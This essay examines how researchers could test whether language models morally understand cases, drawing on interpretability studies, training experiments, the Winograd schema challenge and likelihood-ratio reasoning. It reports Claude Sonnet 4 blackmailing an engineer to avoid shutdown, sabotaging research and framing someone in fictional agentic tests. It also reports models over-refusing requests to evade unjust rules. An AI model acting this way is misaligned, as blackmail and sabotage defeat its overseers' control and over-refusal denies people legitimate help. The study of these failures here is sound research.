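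The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests to get around a bad rule. Even when a request didn't call for information that could be dangerous in other hands, they refused 59.6 percent of the time. They did treat bad and fair rules somewhat differently, helping with 24.6 percent of the requests to get around bad rules and 4.2 percent of the requests to get around fair ones. Grok-4 helped most often, in 58.0 percent of the cases with bad rules, but it also helped people get around fair rules a third of the time.

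The model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5 percent of the cases with bad rules, and in more than half of its refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognize that a rule is questionable but refuse anyway, and that something overrides their moral judgment.

The measure doesn't quite show a conflict between judgment and conduct, which would require a model to judge that it ought to help and then not do so. A model counted as discussing the problem whether or not it agreed that the rule was bad. GPT-5.4 did the counting, and it found more discussion than human reviewers did. Someone can also think a rule is unjust and still have a reason not to help break it. A lawyer may despise a landlord's policy but advise a tenant to challenge it in court, and a chatbot can't check whether the tenant is telling the truth.

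Asking the model whether the rule is fair therefore wouldn't be enough. A tester would have to ask it whether an assistant should help the journalist, given everything in the request, and then check in a separate conversation whether the model helps. If the model regularly said yes but refused to help, its stated judgment wouldn't be controlling its conduct. Unlike Huckleberry Finn, who acted better than his principles, it would be acting worse than its stated judgment.

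The refusals are most relevant to the hypothesis that models respond to surface cues. Requests to evade just and unjust rules share much of their wording, so a model that had learned to refuse anything that looked like rule-breaking would refuse both. The GPT-5.4 models came close to this, helping with at most 10.8 percent of the requests involving bad rules. But a cue can trigger a refusal without being the basis of the model's moral judgment, just as someone who follows a company policy of never giving legal advice may understand why a particular client deserves help.

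A sentimentalist might expect such refusals from a system that reasons without feeling, because it can work out that the journalist has been wronged but isn't moved to do anything about it. Lazar explains the same refusals without appealing to feeling, on the grounds that training has made the models defer to authority. Developers could presumably train a model to help the journalist every time, but this would give a sentimentalist no more reason to think that it cared about him.

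## What a model's internals and training history can add

The same advice about the café could come from a stored column, a prediction of what readers would approve of, or an assessment of what the colleague could lose. When a model's answers fit more than one of these processes, researchers can examine how the model computed them and what text it learned from. This evidence is easier to get for a language model than for a person, because developers can record and change every number inside the model and choose its training data.

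### Finding a moral concept inside a model

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. If the model distinguishes cruelty from bad manners, the points for sentences about cruelty should tend to lie on one side of that space, and how far a sentence's point lies in that direction can serve as a measure of cruelty.

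Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They relied on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern they used about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a man snickering at a cancer patient's bald head, and they had a similar set about breaches of social norms. To find the direction for care, they did the following:

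1. Run the care scenes through the model and average the activations at the last token.
2. Do the same with contrasting scenes, about other concerns or about social norms.
3. Subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction **v**.
4. Score any new text, with activations **h**, by multiplying the matching numbers in **v** and **h** and adding up the results.

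They then scored Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated the relevant posts from a social-norm baseline. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Base models have had no training on human ratings, so the directions can't have come from those ratings. Later training strengthened some of the directions and weakened others.

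### Why changing a direction tells us more than finding it

Finding a direction shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Similarly, the café's till might record who was logged in for each sale, but that doesn't show that the manager checked the record before suspecting the new colleague. To find out, we could secretly change the record and see whether the manager suspected someone else instead.

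In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain the point with a story about a crow. Two friends play the board game Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow that can hear them but can't see the board starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position, so the layout is not a coincidence and the crow must be using the seeds to choose its moves.

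The story describes a real experiment. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, and found they could read the state of every square from its activations. When they altered the activations to flip a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Yu and colleagues intervened in a similar way, by adding a multiple of a moral direction to the activations while the model answered a questionnaire:

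**h′** = **h** + *α***v**

Here *α* sets the strength of the change, and a negative *α* pushes the other way. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's ratings on items about that concern rose or fell roughly in proportion to *α*. The directions therefore affect what the models say about morality. However, the researchers chose the layer in each model where the intervention worked best, and answering a questionnaire about values is quite different from judging a case.

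### Does a direction represent what its name suggests?

Even a successful intervention can mislead us about which concept is responsible. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one steering direction for Kantian ethics and another for utilitarianism in each of three models. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on how far they applied each theory. Telling a model to use one theory raised that theory's score and lowered its rival's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1. Adding either direction moved both scores the same way. The effects of the two directions differed by at most a few hundredths of a point, and the answers were sometimes identical word for word.

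This is because the two directions mostly overlap. We can write the Kantian direction as **s** + **d** and the utilitarian one as **s** − **d**, where **s** is the part they share and **d** is the part that differs. In these terms, **d** made up only 5 to 8 percent of each direction's squared length, and **s** closely resembled the effect of asking a model to apply some ethical framework without naming one. Someone who tested only the Kantian direction might have mistaken this general effect for the model's respect for duty.

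A comparison with random directions wouldn't have exposed the mistake, and *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) relies partly on such a comparison. It reports that a direction separating rule-based from consequence-based questions shifted a model's moral answers about 2.3 times as much as random directions did. Rewriting the question had an effect of similar size, so the direction may represent how the question is framed rather than a way of reasoning about it.

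In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied features, the components into which a separate program breaks down a model's activations. They picked out the features that respond more to moral than to neutral prompts and found that most simply detected the word "morally." These features responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to a phrase about right and wrong, and hardly at all to a moral phrase without the word. A researcher could easily have mistaken them for the model's moral concepts.

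The same study's findings about the components that produce the verdict are more encouraging. In each of 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues identified ten attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they copied these heads' output from one version of a phrase to another, such as from comforting a crying child to mocking one, the model's verdict shifted. The heads affected the verdict whether or not the prompt included "morally." When the researchers disabled them and tested the models on 400 published one-sentence scenarios, the gap between scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts shrank by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent when they disabled ten random heads.

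These heads weren't specifically moral, since they played as large a part in judging rudeness, imprudence, ugliness and bad reasoning as in judging cruelty. The models could still tell these standards apart, and 81 to 92 percent of the time they named the same one as human annotators. But when the researchers removed the direction that marks a case as moral from eight models, the preference for the better act fell by only 2 to 11 percent in seven of them. A simple classifier could also identify the standard as well from ten random heads as from the ten important ones, with 83 percent accuracy, so the information was easy to find even where it had no special role.

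A shared mechanism for moral and other judgments doesn't count against understanding. Some psychologists think people also use one general capacity to judge a theft and a rude remark, and someone can understand why theft is wrong without a part of the brain reserved for moral judgment. But researchers can't establish moral understanding by locating a moral module, because these models don't seem to have one.

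### Three kinds of understanding and a mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz try to say what inside a model would count as understanding. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions of the bridge in many languages and to photographs of it. When they turned the feature up to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

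Understanding the state of the world connects concepts into facts and keeps track of them as they change, as Othello-GPT does with the discs.

Principled understanding replaces a store of facts with the rule behind them. The best example comes from a small model that learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. At first it memorized the sums it saw and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the new ones right too. Researchers found that it had learned to treat each number *a* as an angle, *θₐ* = 2π*a*/113, and to add angles using formulas such as

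cos(*θₐ* + *θ_b*) = cos *θₐ* cos *θ_b* − sin *θₐ* sin *θ_b*

Angles wrap around by themselves, so one procedure gives the right answer to every sum, including those the model never saw.

In the café case, a model with conceptual understanding would connect "stealing from the till," "helping himself to the takings" and "borrowing" without permission. The model would also have to keep track of who took the money and who is under suspicion. Principled understanding would require a compact procedure for reaching verdicts from facts like these, which the model could also apply to thefts unlike any in its training data. Liga and colleagues found components that help produce verdicts, but they can't yet say what those components compute. The evidence for principled understanding is therefore much better in arithmetic than in ethics.

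Beckmann and Queloz also warn that a model rarely uses just one mechanism. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of the total with separate calculations of its final digits. Stored text, crude shortcuts and general procedures can all contribute to one answer, and other mechanisms can override a good one. Researchers found a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but it was often overridden when the premises sounded silly. Similarly, a model might have a sound procedure for weighing fairness against friendship and still give bad advice because the message resembles a familiar kind of letter.

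They conclude that even broad success on behavioral tests can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or many shortcuts. That conclusion is too strong if the tests include cases where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. But their account explains why a model can pass many such cases and then fail one that looks no harder.

It also suggests a direct test for recall. In one study, researchers removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. If a model treated this way still gave good advice about the café and altered versions of the case, recall would be a poor explanation of its advice.

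### What is wrong and what people call wrong

Opinion prediction is harder to rule out by examining a model's internals. Yu and colleagues built their directions from scenes that people had sorted by moral concern, and checked them against posts that people had labeled. A direction found this way may represent either what is cruel or what people would call cruel. An opinion predictor bases its verdicts on the second, so changing the direction would change its verdicts too.

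Researchers could try to separate moral judgment from opinion prediction by using cases where they differ, such as harmless acts that most people find disgusting. They might use these cases to extract a direction for "most people would disapprove," remove it, and see whether the model still objected to letting the colleague take the blame. If the objection disappeared, the model was probably relying on a forecast of opinion. If the objection survived, that explanation would be less likely, but the researchers might have missed part of the forecast, because removing one component seldom removes a whole process. For example, disabling the ten attention heads that Liga and colleagues identified left most of a model's preference for the better act intact.

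Suppose the researchers did trace the whole process, and found that the model reached its verdict directly from the colleague's innocence and the loss she faced, without estimating anyone's reaction. An internalist who requires only causal sensitivity to moral reasons should then agree that the model understands. A sentimentalist would object that the finding doesn't show any feeling. Searle could reply that the researchers had merely described a program. A behaviorist might find the discovery useful for predicting the model's behavior but deny that understanding ever depended on it. Beckmann and Queloz can call the mechanism understanding because they started by defining understanding as a grasp of connections, but their evidence gives people who reject that definition no reason to accept it. Block's argument that the process matters doesn't establish the definition either.

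### A machine that has never heard of right and wrong

Developers could also control what a model learns from, instead of looking inside it. In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed such a test for consciousness, designed to avoid what Andrews and Birch later called the gaming problem. Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* describes two steps. Developers first keep a machine from learning what people say about consciousness and related ideas such as souls, ghosts, reincarnation and out-of-body experiences. Then they see whether it comes up with such ideas or grasps them easily, in which case the source is probably its own experience.

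The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), asks whether anyone could build a language model that describes consciousness without having trained on anything close to the subject. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) argues that a model that has never encountered the relevant language probably won't understand the questions, while one that has may only be repeating what it read. Nautilus suggests that such a test could persuade only people who are skeptical enough to need it but not so skeptical that they would dismiss the result.

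A moral version would have to withhold far more. Developers would need to remove laws, sermons, advice columns, apologies, complaints and most novels. Words like "steal," "cheat" and "generous" contain a judgment. Even plain descriptions of behavior would be a problem, because a model that read about people shunning thieves could infer that they disapproved of theft. After all these cuts, the model might not know what a job means to the person who holds it, and without that knowledge it couldn't see why losing one unfairly matters.

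If such a model objected to letting the colleague take the blame, the result would be remarkable, because the model would have had no verdicts to recall and no recorded opinions to predict from. But if it failed to object, we would learn very little. Schneider and Turner assume that a conscious machine can draw ideas from its own private experience, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for morality. Perhaps an intelligent system could work out that causing pointless suffering is wrong. But if people discover morality only by living together and making demands on one another, neither an isolated machine nor an isolated person would discover it.

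It would also be unfair to make passing the test a requirement for understanding, because children hear "that's not fair" and "say sorry" for years before anyone credits them with much moral understanding. Gilestro accepts that some complaints about training data are still justified. A complaint is justified when the data contains the answer to the test question, but not when the data only taught the model what fairness is.

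A more practical test would withhold one moral subject from the training data instead of all of morality. Othello-GPT was trained without any games that followed a certain opening, about a quarter of the possible games, and it still made legal moves in those games. Developers could let a model read about promises, theft and harm but remove everything about people taking the blame for others, and then ask about the café. Good answers would show that it could extend what it had learned, as Hills's fourth ability requires. This would rule out recall more reliably than searching the training data afterward. An opinion predictor could still pass, because people's views about theft and harm are a good guide to their views about blame.

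### Training on good conduct and training on reasons

Developers can also vary how they teach a model and see how far each lesson carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which aimed to correct a fault in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In fictional tests where it worked as an agent, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. On average, it did such things in 22 percent of runs.

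The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. Although the examples closely resembled the tests, the rate fell only to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of situation, using instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethical obligations. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant again resisted every temptation, but more often explained why. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

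Another dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant, which never faced the temptation itself, gave careful advice. This training worked about as well with roughly a tenth as much text. On a broader set of checks, it also led to better behavior than training on the lookalike temptations.

We would expect these results if learning reasons helps a model handle new cases. When a model that has seen only refusals to commit blackmail gets a chance to frame someone, it is in much the same position as Hills's Eleanor, because it has a verdict on one kind of case and no basis for extending it to another.

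However, the experiments changed more than the reasons. The instructions behind the best responses also told the assistant to be open, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so the examples may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations. For the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, and without it the rate was 19 percent. But rewriting could improve both the advice and the reasons for it. A clearer comparison would keep every action the same and give one model relevant reasons and another irrelevant reasons of equal length.

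Teaching a model reasons may not be necessary for broad improvement either. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for beneficial traits also improved its behavior across subjects and under prompts designed to make it misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching principles and showing good conduct seemed to work best together.

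The training might also have taught the model to play a principled character. Kutasov and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and trained some models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's values. The best combination reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. After this kind of training, though, a model could still give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. In one of the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The reasons against sabotaging someone's research don't depend on the AI's name, so a model that understood them should behave equally well under any name.

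## What would make a test decisive

Evidence from a model's behavior, its internals and its training history has in each case fit more than one explanation of its moral verdicts. Researchers who study common sense had the same problem with a test that its designers thought no system could pass without understanding.

### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with questions about pronouns. In one of them, the reader has to say what is too big in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" changes it to the suitcase. Levesque named these pairs of sentences Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used the first such pair in his 1972 thesis.

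A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ only in a word or phrase that changes the answer, so always picking the first noun works only half the time. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) also rules out sentences that a program could solve by word association. It rejects one about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Its strongest claim is that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is almost certainly thinking, in the full sense we usually reserve for people. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern settled for the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people.

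At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 percent on similar questions. By the end of 2019, a language model had scored 90.1 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences, close to the human score of about 95 percent. But many researchers denied that this showed common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), co-written by two people who had helped propose the challenge, says that solving the schemas is no substitute for the ability to do commonsense reasoning.

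### When it is fair to revise a test

This could look like moving the goalposts. Gilestro sees a warning sign when people dismiss each benchmark as soon as machines pass it, though he allows that revising a single benchmark can be reasonable.

It is fair to revise a test after a machine passes it if there is evidence, apart from the pass itself, that a system could pass without the ability being tested. The best evidence is a specific shortcut that accounts for the score. Critics whose only new evidence is that a machine passed are changing the standard because it was met, unless they objected beforehand. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did so in February 2011, when he warned Ernest Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for solving Winograd schemas "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever."

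Researchers found shortcuts in the Winograd sentences, but not all of these shortcuts explain how models passed the test. Trichelair and colleagues identified 37 sentences that could be solved with simple word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" points to the roof because people talk about repairing roofs much more than repairing trees. But Elazar, Zhang and colleagues found in *Back to Square One* (2021) that leaving these sentences out lowered the score of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, only from 89.7 to 89.5 percent.

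Elazar and colleagues also gave the model only the part of each sentence that contained the pronoun, such as "because it is too large." Nobody could answer properly from that part alone, yet the model scored 65 percent, when guessing would have scored 50. The sentences therefore contained unintended cues. But cues that produce a score of only 65 percent on their own can't fully explain a score of 90.

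When the researchers gave credit only for complete pairs, the score fell from 89.7 to 79.4 percent. Most of that fall comes from the stricter marking, because a model that made mistakes at random at the original rate would get about 0.897², or 80 percent, of the pairs right.

A better explanation of the pass is that RoBERTa had practiced on about 41,000 similar questions. Elazar and colleagues tested models without this practice, asking them to fill in "large" or "small" instead of choosing between the trophy and the suitcase. When scored by pairs, the models did no better than chance. A skill gained through practice can still be real, and the new format may have been harder for other reasons. But Levesque and colleagues had intended the schemas for systems that hadn't trained on them, so critics who objected to the practice were asking for the test to be used as intended.

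Evidence also came from outside the test. Kocijan and colleagues report that models that chose the right noun often couldn't identify the correct explanation for their choice. Together with the practice and the missed cues, this evidence made it fair to deny that the 2019 systems had shown common sense.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased questions from WinoGrande, a large set of commonsense reasoning questions, and all ten models tested did worse. Llama 2 70B's accuracy, for example, fell from 78 to 70 percent. Memorization explained little of the models' performance. But the researchers also changed how they scored the answers, which may account for some of the drop. A drop like this is a reason to trust the original score less, but it doesn't show which shortcut, if any, the models used.

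The same standard applies to moral tests. Suppose a chatbot passes a long series of cases like the café theft, and a critic then notices that the right option was always the longer one. If a program that just picks the longer option does equally well, the critic can fairly reject the result. But a critic has given no reason to reject it if their only argument is that a chatbot passed, so the cases can't have required understanding.

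### Weighing a result against a named rival

Levesque and colleagues correctly thought that 50 questions would be enough to rule out guessing, but the 2019 systems didn't pass by guessing. A test can decisively rule out one rival explanation without helping to rule out another, so testers have to say which explanation their test is meant to rule out.

For a test to be decisive against a rival, its result must be likely if the model understands and unlikely if the rival explanation is true. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Write *U* for understanding, *R* for the rival and *E* for the result. Bayes' rule then gives

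P(*U* | *E*) / P(*R* | *E*) = [P(*U*) / P(*R*)] × [P(*E* | *U*) / P(*E* | *R*)]

In words, the odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a test has 20 new, independent minimal pairs, and a model passes a pair by judging both versions correctly. Assume that a model that understands passes each pair with probability 0.9, one that responds to surface cues with probability 0.6, and one that predicts popular opinion with probability 0.88, which is high because popular opinion is right about most cases. The model being tested passes 18 of the 20 pairs.

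| Hypothesis | Chance of passing each pair | Chance of exactly 18 passes | Likelihood ratio in favor of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.90 | 28.5% | – |
| Surface-cue response | 0.60 | 0.31% | 92 to 1 |
| Opinion prediction | 0.88 | 27.4% | 1.04 to 1 |

The likelihood ratios come from

(0.9 / 0.6)^18 × (0.1 / 0.4)^2 ≈ 92

(0.9 / 0.88)^18 × (0.1 / 0.12)^2 ≈ 1.04

Someone who began by thinking surface-cue response was ten times as likely as understanding should now think understanding is about nine times as likely as surface-cue response. If they began with the same ratio for opinion prediction, they have almost no reason to change their mind. More pairs of this kind would hardly help, because if the model kept passing nine in ten, reaching 92 to 1 against opinion prediction would take about 2,270 pairs.

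### Overlapping cases and guessed pass rates

Even the figure of 92 depends on the pairs being independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that if a model always gets a group of related questions all right or all wrong, the whole group counts as one observation. Suppose the 20 pairs are really ten stories, each told once in a café and once in a bookshop, and the model always passes or fails both tellings. The 18 passes are then nine passes out of ten, and the likelihood ratio is

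(0.9 / 0.6)^9 × (0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 9.6

Questions in real tests can overlap more than this. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the uncertainty in a model's score was about three times what it would be if the questions were independent. The test was therefore only about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. If the 20 moral pairs overlapped as much, they would count as about two independent pairs, and the ratio would fall to roughly 1.6.

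The ratio of 92 also depends on the guess that surface cues yield the right verdicts in 60 percent of pairs. If they do so in 80 percent, the ratio drops to about 2. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" predicted that shortcuts would do no better than chance, but half-sentences were enough for 65 percent accuracy.

Testers should therefore measure what a rival can do. Following Elazar and colleagues, they could show a model only the sentence that differs between two versions of a case. If it still gives the expected verdicts in most pairs, the wording of that sentence is enough to produce them. The same experiment can settle a dispute after a model passes. A critic who says that surface cues would have been enough is making a claim about P(*E* | *R*), which testers can check by running a system that has only the cues.

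### Where popular opinion goes wrong

To tell whether a system understands morality or only predicts people's opinions, testers need cases that most people get wrong. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Moral heuristics* that there are many such cases, because people judge by moral rules of thumb that generally work well but sometimes lead to mistaken and even absurd conclusions.

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published a good example in 2003. They asked people to choose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 percent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 percent, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the air bag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first, which nearly doubled their risk. They seem to have followed a rule against trusting anyone or anything that might cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. That rule is sensible when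 choosing a babysitter, but here it leads to more deaths.

To make this a moral test, a tester could ask which kind of fire door a school ought to install, with similar numbers and no mention of air bags. Suppose a model with good judgment gets such cases right with probability 0.8, and a model that predicts popular opinion with probability 0.2. If a model gets four out of five right, the likelihood ratio is

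(0.8 / 0.2)^4 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 64

Five cases of this sort are much better evidence against opinion prediction than the 20 minimal pairs.

But someone has to decide that most people are wrong. Sunstein's reply to his critics, *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, maintains that we can identify such errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. *Do normative standards advance our understanding of moral judgment?* (2005) questions whether researchers should call moral judgments errors at all. It proposes assessing them for subjective rationality instead, which roughly means asking whether a judgment makes sense by the person's own standards.

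The air bag case holds up fairly well even by that standard. A person might sincerely think it is worse to be killed by a safety device than by a crash. To prefer the first air bag for this reason, they would have to think it at least 100 times worse, since the second prevents 100 deaths for each one it causes. Few people would accept that once they had seen the numbers. Many other supposed errors can't be checked by a calculation like this, so Sunstein's critics can reasonably say that a tester who marks the public wrong about, say, punishment or cloning is just treating their own moral view as correct.

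Questions that most people get wrong can also only help rule out that a model is predicting popular opinion. A model could still choose the right air bag by predicting what a risk analyst would say, perhaps without weighing the deaths itself. Ruling that out would require questions that experts get wrong, and few people are qualified to grade the answers.

### Marking without an answer key

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a domain as being able to answer questions about it satisfactorily, and examines how many questions a test needs. In ethics, deciding which answers are satisfactory is harder than deciding how many questions to ask.

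Testers in mathematics can avoid this problem by using unsolved questions. Gilestro mentions an AI system that solved five open problems from a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so the system couldn't have been predicting an accepted solution, but mathematicians could check its work. Nobody can check a moral conclusion this way, so testers have to mark moral answers by other means.

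One way to test a model is to check whether its answers are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for sets of questions whose correct answers must stand in a certain relation, whatever those answers are. If a model's answers break the relation, at least one must be wrong. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. We can tell that something is wrong here without knowing whether the suspect should get bail.

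In the café case, it could be defensible for the model to say that the woman may keep quiet if one innocent colleague will lose her job, but not if two will. The model couldn't defend allowing silence only when two will. Even this check relies on the moral premise that harming a second innocent person doesn't make silence more acceptable. Almost everyone accepts that premise, whatever they think the woman should do.

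Fluri and colleagues also show why a few inconsistencies shouldn't count for too much, since even a system that is very good at a task can have them. The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human. When there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board can't affect who is winning. Yet in 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions, this changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

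Consistency also doesn't establish good judgment, since a model can be consistently wrong. Consistency checks are most useful where people's verdicts are inconsistent, because a model that only predicts people's opinions should reproduce the inconsistency. For example, people judge trolley problems differently depending on the order in which they see them.

Another substitute is to assess whether a verdict is reasonable and consistent, as Snoswell and colleagues recommend, instead of whether it matches a single right answer. For the café worker, markers might accept either going to the manager today or giving the friend until the end of the week, but reject letting the colleague take the blame. This is fairer to a model that takes a minority view for good reasons, but it is nearly useless for detecting opinion prediction, because markers will almost always accept the most popular answer.

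Testers could also check whether a model's argument eventually persuades people who first rejected its conclusion. They would record a group of readers' opinions on new questions and select the questions on which the model disagrees with nearly every reader. The readers would then study the model's argument and the best replies to it, and give their opinions again some months later. A model that was only predicting the readers' first opinions wouldn't have disagreed with them.

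This resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which Sunstein describes as coherence among our judgments at all levels of generality. But a persuasive model could talk people into a bad conclusion. To check for this, the testers could have the same model argue for the opposite verdict with a second group. If both groups changed their minds equally often, the experiment would have measured persuasiveness.

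A model might still pass by predicting what people would think after months of reflection. But to do this for questions nobody had discussed, it would have to work out which arguments would survive criticism, and that is much of what we mean by good moral judgment.

### A protocol

A test that both skeptics and defenders of a model could accept might go as follows.

1. **Name the rivals and measure them.** "Imitation" is too vague to test. The testers should say, for example, that they want to rule out surface-cue response and the prediction of popular opinion. They should then find out how well each method does on the test, using a system that sees only the altered sentence and a group of people who forecast the majority's answers.

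2. **Publish the predictions and the pass mark in advance.** In the example with 20 pairs, a pass mark of 18 would let through only 0.4 percent of models that respond to surface cues, but it would also fail about a third of the models that understand. A pass mark of 16 would let through 5 percent of the first kind and 96 percent of the second. Either might be reasonable, depending on which mistake matters more, but nobody should choose between them after seeing the score.

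3. **Use unseen cases.** People who don't work for the developer should write them after the model's training has ended, with new structures as well as new wording, and make them look like ordinary requests. They should also keep some in reserve. Davis wrote another 60 Winograd schemas in 2015 and didn't publish them, so a later tester could use them to see whether a high score on the published ones carried over.

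4. **Test people too.** Kilov and colleagues did this with their new cases. If people whose judgment we trust do badly, there is probably something wrong with the cases or the marking. Their scores also show whether it was realistic to expect a judge who understands to pass nine pairs in ten.

5. **Have both sides state what would change their minds.** Skeptics should answer Gilestro's concession test, and defenders should say in advance which failures would make them withdraw their claim.

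The Winograd challenge lacked this last step. In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked its proposers whether a system's success would by itself convince them that it was intelligent. If they had published an answer then, people would have known what to conclude in 2019.

For a test based on the café case, a skeptic might agree to drop the explanation that the model is responding to surface cues if it passed 16 of the 20 pairs. If it also correctly answered four of the five questions that most people get wrong, the skeptic might drop the explanation that it is predicting popular opinion. A defender might agree to withdraw the claim of understanding if the model did no better on those five than the people who forecast the majority's answers. A sentimentalist could say beforehand that a pass would show only that the model reasons well.
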